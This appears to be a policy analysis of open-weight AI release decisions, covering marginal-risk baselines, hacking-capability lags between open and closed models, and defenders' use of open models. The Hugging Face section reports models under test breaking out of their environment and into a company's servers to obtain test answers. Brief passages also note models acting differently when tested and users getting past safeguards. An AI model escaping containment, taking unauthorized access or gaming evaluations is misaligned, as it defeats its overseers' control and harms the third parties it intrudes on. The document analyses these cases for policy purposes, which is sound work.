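The most serious problem with marginal risk is that the baseline keeps changing. If each developer compares its model with the latest ones available, every release may look harmless while the total danger keeps rising. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) likens this to boiling a frog. Suppose developers accept any release that adds fewer than 0.02 successful attacks. If ten releases in a row each raise the two expert groups' chance of success by 0.9 percentage points, each release adds 0.018 successful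 attacks and passes. Together, they raise that chance from 5% to 14% and add 0.18 successful attacks, nine times the limit for a single release.

Wallace and colleagues warned of this danger in their own method and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two possible baselines for comparison. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only 2023 technology. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available.

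The post-AI baseline suits a single developer deciding whether to publish a model, because it measures what that decision would change. If an equivalent model is already on thousands of computers, withholding another copy protects nobody, however dangerous both models are. But a government should ask whether the whole series of releases has gone too far, and answering that requires a fixed baseline.

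The reply also leaves out that a release becomes part of the next developer's baseline and makes that developer's model look safer. According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, some companies' safety policies let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. Under such policies, the first company to publish a slightly more dangerous model makes it easier for others to follow. An estimate of that model's marginal risk should therefore include some of the risk from what the others then do, even though this would be hard to calculate.

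The forum post *Marginal risk is BS* objects on moral grounds. It argues that "everyone else is doing it" is rarely an acceptable excuse for endangering people's lives, and that companies ought to coordinate to avoid unacceptable risks. It criticizes the policy more than individual companies, which seems right. One company's refusal to publish a redundant model is only symbolic unless it persuades others, but the releases will never stop if the whole industry treats redundancy as permission.

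Some dangers also appear only after the comparison. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites DeepSeek R1, which users could later retrain and whose stronger reasoning made misuse more practical for anyone who got past its safeguards. The framework recommends that developers define in advance the conditions under which they must test again.

### Which baseline

Developers don't agree on what to compare their models with. GovAI lists several options, including human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date and the company's own previous model. The choice can greatly change the estimate of marginal risk. Suppose a novice has a 0.01% chance of success with no AI, 0.08% with the models already published and 0.1% with a new one. For ten novices, the new model adds 0.009 expected successful attacks compared with no AI, but only 0.002 compared with the models already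 published.

Google uses both baselines in the same document. In a footnote, it says that the additional harm in its danger levels is relative to a world without generative AI. When Google decides whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable, though, it may consider whether other companies' models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. If so, its own release probably adds little risk. These are compatible, because the first baseline is for deciding when a model needs attention and the second is for deciding what to do about it. But a reader who sees only "marginal risk" in a company's announcement can't tell which baseline is meant. The obvious remedy is for companies to publish both figures and name the models in the comparison. Their results still wouldn't be fully comparable, because they also use different tests, but it would be harder for them to choose the most flattering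 baseline.

Closed models are an especially doubtful baseline because a closed model with working safeguards may be much less useful to an attacker than an equally capable open one. When OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3 in biology, it used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, as an upper estimate of what an attacker might get by tricking the public version. If o3's safeguards mostly worked, the comparison understated the danger of gpt-oss relative to the public o3.

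The size of the error depends on how often attackers get past the safeguards. In the invented case, suppose a closed model with the same abilities is already on sale, and let q be the chance that an expert group can get dangerous help from it. The group's chance of success before the open release is then 5% + q × 3%. The open release adds the full 0.06 attacks if the safeguards never fail, 0.03 if they fail half the time, and none if they always fail.

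Kapoor and colleagues anticipated this and warned against assuming that closed models are safer without checking their defences. Some evidence suggests that the defences of 2025 were weak. In the trial by Zhang, Knight and their co-authors, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive biological information from the models. But q may not be close to 1 for a real attacker, because the participants used a platform that the researchers had set up and had no reason to fear that a company would report them to the police. Open weights remove that fear as well as the refusals, so they could increase the number of people who try.

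### Tests too weak to find a difference

The laboratory trial found no uplift, but so few people completed the core tasks that it could have missed even a large effect. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need roughly 300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6%, and Hong and colleagues had about 77. Their confidence interval for the main result runs from a quarter of the control group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. The trial is evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists in eight weeks, but it does not show that AI makes no difference.

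Several features of these trials could hide uplift. Real attackers may have longer than eight weeks, people are still learning to use the models well, and the models have improved since the trials. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* also notes that some models now behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Other features exaggerate the danger. Hong and colleagues gave their novices a fully equipped laboratory and training in how to use AI, which few malicious loners could expect to have.

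Companies are finding it harder to give firm assurances that their models would not help attackers. In work on attacker profiles, Zhang cites Anthropic's admission in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes for weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic expected that clearly ruling this out with current methods might soon be difficult or impossible.

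A developer doesn't have to treat every inconclusive trial as a warning, however. It can check whether its decision changes when it uses the top of the plausible range instead of the middle. For the laboratory tasks, the top of the pooled range is an improvement of 2.62 times. In the invented case, this would add 0.0016 attacks by novices, still far less than the experts' share. A newer model would need a wider range. A more precise trial would not change the decision if the release looks acceptable even at the top of the range. If it looks acceptable only in the middle, the developer should run a better trial before publishing.

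## What open weights add for states

The state programme in the invented case gained nothing from a new open model because its chance of success was already 90%. It is broadly true that states have the greatest capacity to do harm, and that private companies' closed models have set the frontier of AI while open models have followed. People who think real states also gain nothing from open models tend to cite both facts. But the closed models belong to companies, and a government benefits from one only if it can get hold of it.

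Leading states employ expert hackers and weapons scientists, and they can carry out the thefts at the top of RAND's scale. Some also have capable domestic AI developers. When the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, published the weights of its model GLM-5.3 in 2026, the release probably gave Beijing little that it could not have obtained by asking the company. A ban on everything the top tier could misuse would block nearly every release, but almost all of them would pass a rule based only on how much a model adds to the strongest state's abilities.

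The UK AI Security Institute has tracked the hacking ability of AI models since 2023, and the most capable models have always been closed, according to its July 2026 study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On a general index of AI ability, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put two closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, in joint first place in October. A new open model therefore usually spreads abilities that closed models already had.

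Open weights add little for a state that has its own frontier developer or a stolen copy of a frontier model. They matter more to a state with neither, because the best models belong to foreign companies that can monitor its use and close its accounts. An open model may be the best one such a state can use freely.

### Four to seven months

UK AISI tested two Chinese open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (released in June 2026) and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. It began with 70 short tasks, each testing one skill, such as finding a software flaw. Eighteen tasks suited a technical person with little security experience, 25 suited someone with one to three years of it, 19 someone with three to ten years, and eight someone with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty. V4-Pro matched a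 closed model from five months earlier. In similar tests of open models from January to September 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

The second test was a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines. A complete attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was released seven months before it and was already behind the frontier at the time. UK AISI gives these results less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

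The open models were cheaper. At advertised prices, a full-length run on the network cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and V4-Pro cost $0.28.

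The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, came to a similar conclusion in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI found that the model's hacking ability was close to that of a closed model from February 2026, and that its general ability was close to that of a closed model from December 2025.

A lag of a few months can still mean a large gap in ability. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. The open model GLM-5.2 matched models from before those jumps. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% and Mythos Preview 57.2%. UK AISI warned that it could not predict from its study whether open models would make the same jump.

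### Kimi K3

In July, the British and American institutes jointly tested the next leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, shortly before its weights were released. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) again used ExploitBench, which covers 41 flaws in part of the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 produced no full exploits, which let the attacker run any code on the target. The leading US models produced them for 20 of the flaws on average. The test also gives credit for partial progress, and by that measure Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24%.

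On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if somebody directed it to and gave it initial access.

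The institutes attached several caveats. The simulated network has no defenders, attackers are not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers deliberately left a route through. The results are preliminary, and the estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability comes from ExploitBench alone. The institutes also switched off the US models' outer safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot do, so the gap may have been smaller for an attacker who had to use the public versions. The versions without safeguards would be the right comparison for a state that had stolen the US models' weights.

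The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests a reason for the gap. Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's model Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a developer that copied Fable's answers would collect few examples of hacking. This explanation is plausible but unproven. If it is correct, safeguards on closed models also limit the hacking ability of open models trained on their outputs, at least until developers find another way to teach hacking.

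### Newer measurements

The reassurance from Kimi K3's result did not last long. In August, Z.ai announced that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the model's safeguards (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). By late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues had found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself, which Mythos Preview had been the first model to do five months earlier (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). Fasano and colleagues wrote for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but they also report that CAISI rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for hacking.

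The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the firm's best result for an open model, but still behind the leading models. Jaeho Lee of the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each, as described in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (2026).

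In November two US congressional committees concluded that nobody could still assume Chinese models were safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Their joint report, from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, relies partly on the comparison between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview. But Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Barry appears to count back from October, when GLM-5.3 had already been out for over a month, and an open model falls further behind until a better one replaces it.

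*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) shows this effect on an index of general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. Mozilla, which favours open models, measures the lag in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) by the length of the tasks a model can complete.

| Measurement | Open model | Ability | Lag |
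|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Leading open models | Length of task | About 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | About 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the leading US open model | General | About 6 months |

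Since these studies use different tests and starting dates, the table can't show whether the gap widened or narrowed during 2026. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. None of the studies covers weapons, and UK AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about other abilities from hacking.

### What states have done with open models

Chinese hackers use open models, which suggests that even the strongest states have something to gain from them. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports a finding by TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, that state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI for routine work and for writing advanced malicious software. The researchers could not always identify the model, but they said DeepSeek's models were popular because they perform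 well and hackers can customise them. AI may not account for all of the increase, because the finding only compares attacks before and after the groups began using it.

The finding fits an argument Uren made in June in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. Uren thought that open models could not yet run a whole hacking campaign alone but were already speeding up the work of experts, whom states employ in large numbers.

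It also exposes a weakness in the invented case, which held the number of attempts fixed. That may be reasonable for a weapon of mass destruction, since a lack of staff is usually not what stops a government from using one. But an intelligence agency probably has more espionage targets than people to work on them. If a model let the state programme attack two targets instead of one, with the same 90% chance each time, it would add 0.9 successful attacks on average, compared with 0.069 from all the other attackers in the case combined. A developer that looked only at the state's chance of success per attempt would miss this increase.

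Some of that gain would exist without publication, however. DeepSeek could supply its models to the Chinese government privately, so Chinese state hackers would have most of their advantage anyway. Publication makes a larger difference to governments that DeepSeek would not have supplied.

Other reported cases are weaker evidence about states' use of open weights. Poireault (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*, describes a Chinese-speaking attacker who targeted Asian organisations. The House committees cite public reports that whoever broke into several South Korean banks in autumn 2026 used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. Neither the language nor the model shows that a government was responsible. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the American defence contractor Booz Allen, mentions that suspected Chinese actors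 reportedly used autonomous AI against several government bodies in an Asian country by mid-August. Even if they did, the AI may not have been an open model. The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in autumn 2025, which Booz Allen calls the first large one conducted almost entirely by AI, used Anthropic's own closed model.

### Money and secrecy

A cheap model could help even a rich state attack more often. At UK AISI's prices, 10,000 runs on the simulated network would cost about $850,000 with Opus 4.5 and $12,000 with V4-Pro, though V4-Pro would not get as far. An agency that can spend $10 million on a single operation, as RAND assumes for the second-highest tier, might not care much about the saving, but a poorer government would care more.

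A strong state may value secrecy more than money. Anthropic could discover the 2025 campaign because the attackers used its service, but no company can see what a state does with weights on the state's own computers. Kang Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. A state could avoid a foreign company's monitoring by using its own private model, but a published model also makes the attacker harder to identify. Almost anyone could have left traces of DeepSeek on a hacked server, while traces of a model that only one government had would point to that government.

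Secrecy may increase the number of attacks, because a government that expects to escape blame has less reason to hold back. It does not raise s, the chance that an attack succeeds. A developer would find any increase in attacks very hard to estimate, but shouldn't assume that it is zero.

### States below the top

States vary widely in what they can do without help. Suppose a middle-ranking state has one programme with a 30% chance of success, and an open model raises this to 40%. The release then adds 0.1 expected successful attacks, more than the total for all the attackers in the original case. Such a state has enough trained people to use the model well, but few enough that it still needs the help. Anthropic was referring to states of roughly this kind when it acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state weapons programmes.

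Middle-ranking states are also better able than individuals to run the largest models. Kimi K3's weights consist of 2.8 trillion numbers, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Most governments can afford the computers to run a model of that size.

A proxy, such as a militia or criminal gang working for a state, could gain even more. Its sponsor may be unwilling to lend it the state's best hacking tools, which could leak or reveal who supplied them. An open model carries neither risk, and the sponsor can run it for the proxy if the proxy lacks the hardware. Release rules that sort attackers into states and non-states can easily overlook this arrangement.

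### If open models catch up

Closed models have led for the past few years, but that could change. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. Closed models can currently complete tasks about 1.74 times as long. If both trends continued from September 2026, open models would catch up in about 11 months.

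There are good reasons to doubt this extrapolation. The House committees believe much of China's apparent progress comes from copying American models, and a developer that depends on copying can get close to the leader but will struggle to pass it. They also cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A government that thought its country's models were the world's best would have a strong motive to stop developers from publishing them.

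If open models did reach the frontier, each release could give every government abilities that none had before. Even the strongest states would then gain, so a developer could no longer leave them out when assessing the risks of a release.

### Which states a release decision should consider

A state's baseline includes the best model it can already use, whether somebody published it, a domestic company built it or spies stole it. A developer should therefore concentrate on states that would find its model a clear improvement and that have both the people to exploit it and some reason to attack. These will often be middle-ranking states and the proxies of stronger ones. Outsiders can study their objectives, unlike those of anonymous downloaders, so Smith's tests for ruling out improbable actions are useful again.

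The strongest states belong on the list when a model is better than anything they have, or when it would let them do much more of something they already do. Amazon's release of Ergo in December 2026 probably did little to give states a better model, since Ergo scored 323 on Raschka's index and any government could already download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. If Anthropic published the weights of Claude Fable 5.2, a closed model that scored 368, governments everywhere could gain, including some of the most capable.

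For the same reason, the top tier is still the right one to plan against when a company guards unreleased weights. A leading state gains little by downloading open weights that everyone else has, but it could gain months by stealing a frontier model, and it is one of the few attackers able to do so. A government that stole one of the leading US models in July 2026 could have immediately gained the ability to build full exploits, which Kimi K3 lacked, without the safeguards that restrict paying customers.

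## Defensive benefits lost when weights are withheld

A developer can use attacker tiers to estimate how much releasing a model would help each tier, but no tier covers the hospital, software company or university that would use the same model to protect itself. If the developer counts only attackers, withholding a model will always look at least as safe as publishing it. A bank that buys a stronger vault than it needs wastes only its own money, but a developer that withholds a model needlessly takes a tool away from other organizations' security teams.

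Suppose gangs that already have a capable AI model make 100 attempts a year to break into hospital networks, and 10% succeed. Publishing a similar model would let other gangs make another 20 attempts. If the hospitals gained nothing from the model, successful attacks would rise from 10 to 12 a year. But if the hospitals used it to cut the success rate to 8%, successful attacks would fall to 9.6. Publication reduces the total whenever it brings the success rate below about 8.3%. A planner who looked only at attackers would count the 20 extra attempts but miss the added protection against the original 100.

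The formula for added attacks can include this effect if the developer lets a release lower the chance of success, s, as well as raise it. A release can lower s even for attackers who never use the model.

### What defenders do with their own copy

A defender who relies on a closed model has to send sensitive data to another company, follow that company's rules about security work, and may lose access if the company withdraws the model. A defender who has the weights can run the model on a private network, retrain it for their own systems and keep using it whatever the developer later decides. Safety researchers with the weights can also study the model's internals and test safeguards on it. A developer can give researchers this access without publishing the weights, but then the developer chooses which researchers get it.

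*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), an open letter of 24 July from supporters of open weights, argues that defenders need models with "comparable capabilities" when attackers use advanced AI, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. It accepts that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but opposes a ban. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by early August and read the letter as an attempt to prevent government limits on open models. Nichols (2026), in *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*, reported that Anthropic was notably absent from the signatories.

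Some of the signatories would profit from more open models. Shepard (2026) notes that wider adoption could increase chip sales for companies like Nvidia. OpenAI and Google also signed, though both keep their strongest models closed, so signing evidently doesn't commit a company to much. The letter also offers no way to decide whether a particular model is safe to publish. But its claim about defenders is testable, and Hugging Face, one of the signatories, had just had a relevant experience.

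### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets for download. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent got in through a system for processing datasets, stole credentials and spread to several internal groups of computers over a weekend. It reached some internal data, but the company found no evidence of tampering with its public models. Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring detected the break-in.

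The security team then had to reconstruct the agent's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first sent large amounts of material from the attack to leading closed models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team switched to GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open model, and ran it on the company's own computers. The analysis, which would usually take days, took hours, and the stolen credentials in the log never left the company. Fortune (2026) observed that this switch to a Chinese model attracted more attention than the break-in.

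Hugging Face did not yet know whose model had attacked it. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the attack had come from its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased prototype. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability with fewer safeguards than usual. The models broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's servers to get the answers to the test.

Withholding open weights could not have prevented this attack, since the models behind it were closed. It would have hurt only the defenders, who would have needed an older open model or several more days. Attacker tiers would not have helped anyone foresee the attack, because no person had set out to break into Hugging Face. But this is only one incident, and Hugging Face's business depends on open models.

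The case gives weaker support for publishing the newest models. GLM-5.2 was well behind OpenAI's models at hacking but good enough to analyse what they had done. The defenders needed a capable model that would accept their data, and it didn't have to match the attacker's. If that is typical, defenders lose a lot by having no good open model but much less by waiting a few months for the next one.

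Hugging Face advised defenders to choose a model they can run themselves and have it ready before an incident, though it did not treat the refusals as an argument against safeguards on closed models. OpenAI has since added the company to its trusted access programme, which lets approved defenders use its models for security work. If Hugging Face had joined earlier, the filters on OpenAI's models might not have been a problem. But the team would still have had to send its credentials to an outside company, the same one whose models were being used in the attack.

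### When publication favours defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out a framework for deciding whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. They wrote about AI research, but much of their reasoning also applies to weights. One factor is whether an adequate defence is possible, because without one defenders can do little with what they learn. Another is whether people outside the scientific community would discover the same thing anyway. If attackers soon would, publication mostly helps everyone else.

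Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers not to borrow their conclusions from computer security, where disclosing a software flaw often favours defence. The software's makers learn from the disclosure what to repair, and they can send one patch to every user. Publishing a model gives everyone a better way to look for flaws, but defenders still have to find them, write the patches and get people to install them. The open letter's signatories rely on the same analogy when they cite the security record of open-source software.

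Defences against biological weapons also take much longer to develop and deploy than software patches. A company can patch millions of computers overnight, while the first authorised COVID-19 vaccines arrived about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was a record. A better model may not help defenders much either. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a very capable protein model that might still fail to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. Publishing weights is therefore likely to help defenders much less against biological weapons than against hacking.

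The defensive benefit also depends on who can use the model. A large bank can start using a new one within days, while a small clinic may have no security staff. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) deals with organisations like the clinic, which are slow to adopt new defences. Attackers gain an advantage over defenders who invest nothing, however useful the technology could have been for defence.

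Researchers call the relative advantage of attackers and defenders the offence-defence balance, but the term can refer to how much each side has to spend, how difficult an attack is or how much damage it does. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) concludes that asking which side the balance favours overall is probably not very useful. A developer deciding whether to release a model's weights needs to know only how the release would change the balance.

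The change can depend on how good the models already are. Garfinkel and Dafoe examined in 2019 what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more, and found that the answer varied widely between technologies. Missiles, for example, probably favour attackers. Software can favour either side, as a small invented model shows. Suppose that a program has 1,000 flaws, that attackers and defenders each find a share p of them independently, and that defenders fix every flaw they find. The number left for attackers to use is:

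1,000 × p × (1 − p)

Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, attackers and defenders each find 10% of them independently, and defenders fix the ones they find. Attackers then have about 90 flaws they can use. If better AI raises each side's share to 50%, attackers have about 250, but at 90% they have about 90 again, and at 99% about ten. Giving both sides better models therefore makes the program less safe until each side finds half the flaws, and safer after that.

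This result depends on defenders fixing what they find. If they fix only a share f in time, the number becomes:

1,000 × p × (1 − f × p)

When f is below one half, this number keeps rising as the models improve, and defenders never reach the later stage in which they benefit. Attackers and defenders using the same model will tend to find the same flaws, but this helps defenders only with the flaws they fix.

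### Finding flaws and fixing them

Project Glasswing provides some evidence about f. Anthropic launched it in April 2026 to let selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software before attackers did. Anthropic also searched open-source software itself and reported flaws to the maintainers, who are often volunteers. A dashboard from Anthropic (2026) shows how far this work had got by 2 November:

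| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, in 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. If f were 12% in the invented model and both sides found 90% of the flaws, attackers could use about 800 of them.

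Critics cite a lower number. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck found 217 flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that maintainers had received but not fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that between 8 September and 2 November, total findings grew by nearly 12,000 and fixes by only 15.

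*Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares the two counts. The 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never replied to Anthropic, while the 217 includes only those with the right status in the ledger. The higher figure is therefore probably the better guide to f. The share fixed may also be rising. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) shows that 97 of the 1,596 reported flaws, or about 6%, had been fixed around the middle of the year. If the counts are comparable, the share fixed has since doubled while the number of reports has more than tripled.

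The main shortage is of people to check and repair flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company's staff could not check findings as fast as its models produced them. Anthropic now sends unchecked reports to maintainers who ask for them, so the maintainers do some of the checking. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports and had assessed 34 by early November. Nineteen of the 34 weren't security flaws, and six were minor ones. Since late October, according to Cornelißen, curl has accepted reports of less serious flaws only in public, because so many were arriving from all sources.

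Companies with paid staff have done better. Anthropic reported in May that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. These repairs to companies' own products don't appear in the dashboard, so 12% is too low an estimate for defenders as a whole. Companies can also pay to fix open-source software. *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026) describes one such effort by Red Hat, a subsidiary of IBM.

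Unfixed flaws don't always lead to attacks. VulnCheck attributes 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and knows of only two that attackers have exploited. But most attackers didn't have a model as good as Mythos Preview at the time, and publishing the weights of such a model would have given them one.

These figures weaken the argument that publishing a model lets defenders find flaws first. Many open-source maintainers already have more reports than they can handle, so a model that only found more flaws would add to their backlog, while an attacker may need just one flaw. A model that could also check reports and write reliable patches would help maintainers much more. The figures have little bearing on what happened at Hugging Face, where the security team could act on its analysis without waiting for anyone else to write or install a patch.

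### Early access for selected defenders

Anthropic could give defenders a head start with Mythos Preview because it had not published the weights. Defenders had about five months before GLM-5.3, an open model, could also build complete exploits by itself. As long as open models trail closed ones by some months, defenders can use the closed models to prepare for capabilities that everyone will soon have.

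The value of this time depends on how defenders use it. Even if open-source maintainers made all 629 patches after Glasswing began, they averaged only about 90 a month. At that pace they would need about four years to deal with the other 4,458 reports, although many of those may be duplicates or mistakes. Delaying a comparable open release by another month would therefore give maintainers time for roughly 90 more patches, and give large companies time to patch their own products. The patches would protect users only once installed. Jaeho Lee's cheap attacks on Firefox with GLM-5.3 exploited the interval between a fix and its installation.

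Early access can still be better than publication, because it helps defenders without equipping new attackers. In the hospital example, publication reduced the number of successful attacks from 10 to 9.6. Suppose instead that the developer gave the model only to selected hospitals, which faced 60% of the attempts, and that the success rate of attacks on them fell to 8%. There would be 8.8 successful attacks. In this example, early access is better than publication if the selected hospitals face more than 20% of the attempts. But if the gangs could tell which hospitals had the model and attacked only the others, early access would prevent no attacks.

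Access programmes tend to favour large and established organisations. Glasswing's partners include Microsoft and Cisco, and Anthropic later gave another 150 organisations access to Mythos, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source software usually excludes new projects. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* says the service is for projects that can already keep up with reports of serious flaws. This is sensible given the backlog, but it leaves out many of the projects that most need help. Even Hugging Face, a well-known AI company, joined OpenAI's programme only after the break-in.

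Exclusion from early-access programmes matters less for patching than for investigating break-ins. If Microsoft uses early access to repair Windows, a clinic outside Glasswing is safer once it installs the update. Nobody can investigate a break-in for the clinic in the same way, because the evidence is on its own computers and it may need help urgently. A clinic without early access could still keep an open model ready, or hire a security firm that has one. Since GLM-5.2 was good enough for Hugging Face, developers might be able to meet much of this need by publishing models that newer ones have surpassed.

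## Release rules that look beyond attacker capability

Publishing a model only after newer ones have surpassed it is a release rule in itself, and nobody has to imagine an attacker to apply it. The developer only has to know what other models can do. Other rules require more information:

| Rule | What the developer has to know |
|---|---|
| Capability limit | What a skilled attacker could do with the model |
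| Marginal risk | Also what attackers can already do without it |
| Concordia AI and Z.ai's zones | Also where people will use the model and how well society could cope with misuse |
| Full weighing of costs and benefits | Also how many people would attack, and what the release is worth to everyone else |

Each extra piece of information can correct a mistake that a simpler rule would cause, but the developer can also misjudge that information or skew it in its own favour.

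### Four dimensions

Concordia AI and Z.ai cover most of this information in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026. Their four types of attacker belong to only one of its four dimensions:

- **Deployment environment** is where people run the model and whether anyone supervises it.
- **Threat source** is whatever could set off the harm, which includes accidents and failures in products built on the model as well as attackers.
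- **Enabling capability** is what the model can do without safeguards, especially any ability that decides whether a particular harm is possible at all.
- **Societal resilience** is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it, for example because companies that make DNA to order check for dangerous sequences.

Environment, threat and capability determine how much danger a release creates, and a society's resilience determines how much of that danger it can absorb. A model that is too dangerous to release this year could therefore become acceptable to release next year if defences improve enough.

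Concordia AI and Z.ai want developers to reach an overall judgment, so they provide no scale for the dimensions and no formula for combining them. They accept that different developers will reach different conclusions about the same model. They also refer to the resilience of "the receiving society", but published weights reach every society at once. For an infectious disease, the least prepared country's resilience is probably what matters, since an outbreak there could spread. For fraud, a developer could reasonably add up the damage across countries.

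Concordia AI and Z.ai argue that capability thresholds should be lower for open models than for closed ones, because open models lose the filters and account bans that make closed models less dangerous, and they reach a wider range of people and settings. The two organizations would allow the thresholds to rise again if the open community proved good at spotting threats.

This reasoning is sound, but a developer could easily count the loss of safeguards twice. Suppose that a closed model becomes unacceptable at a score of 50 on a test of dangerous ability, and that a skilled team could raise any open model's score by 10 points with further training. The developer could test the model as released and lower the limit to 40, or test an altered version and keep the limit at 50. Either way, it would block the same models. But if it tests the altered version against the lower limit, it will also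 block models that score between 30 and 40 as released. Concordia AI and Z.ai recommend both lower limits and tests of what a well-resourced team could get out of a model, although they define the lower limit by the model as released. Some extra strictness would still be justified, because altering a model and using it unobserved are separate problems.

### Green, yellow and red

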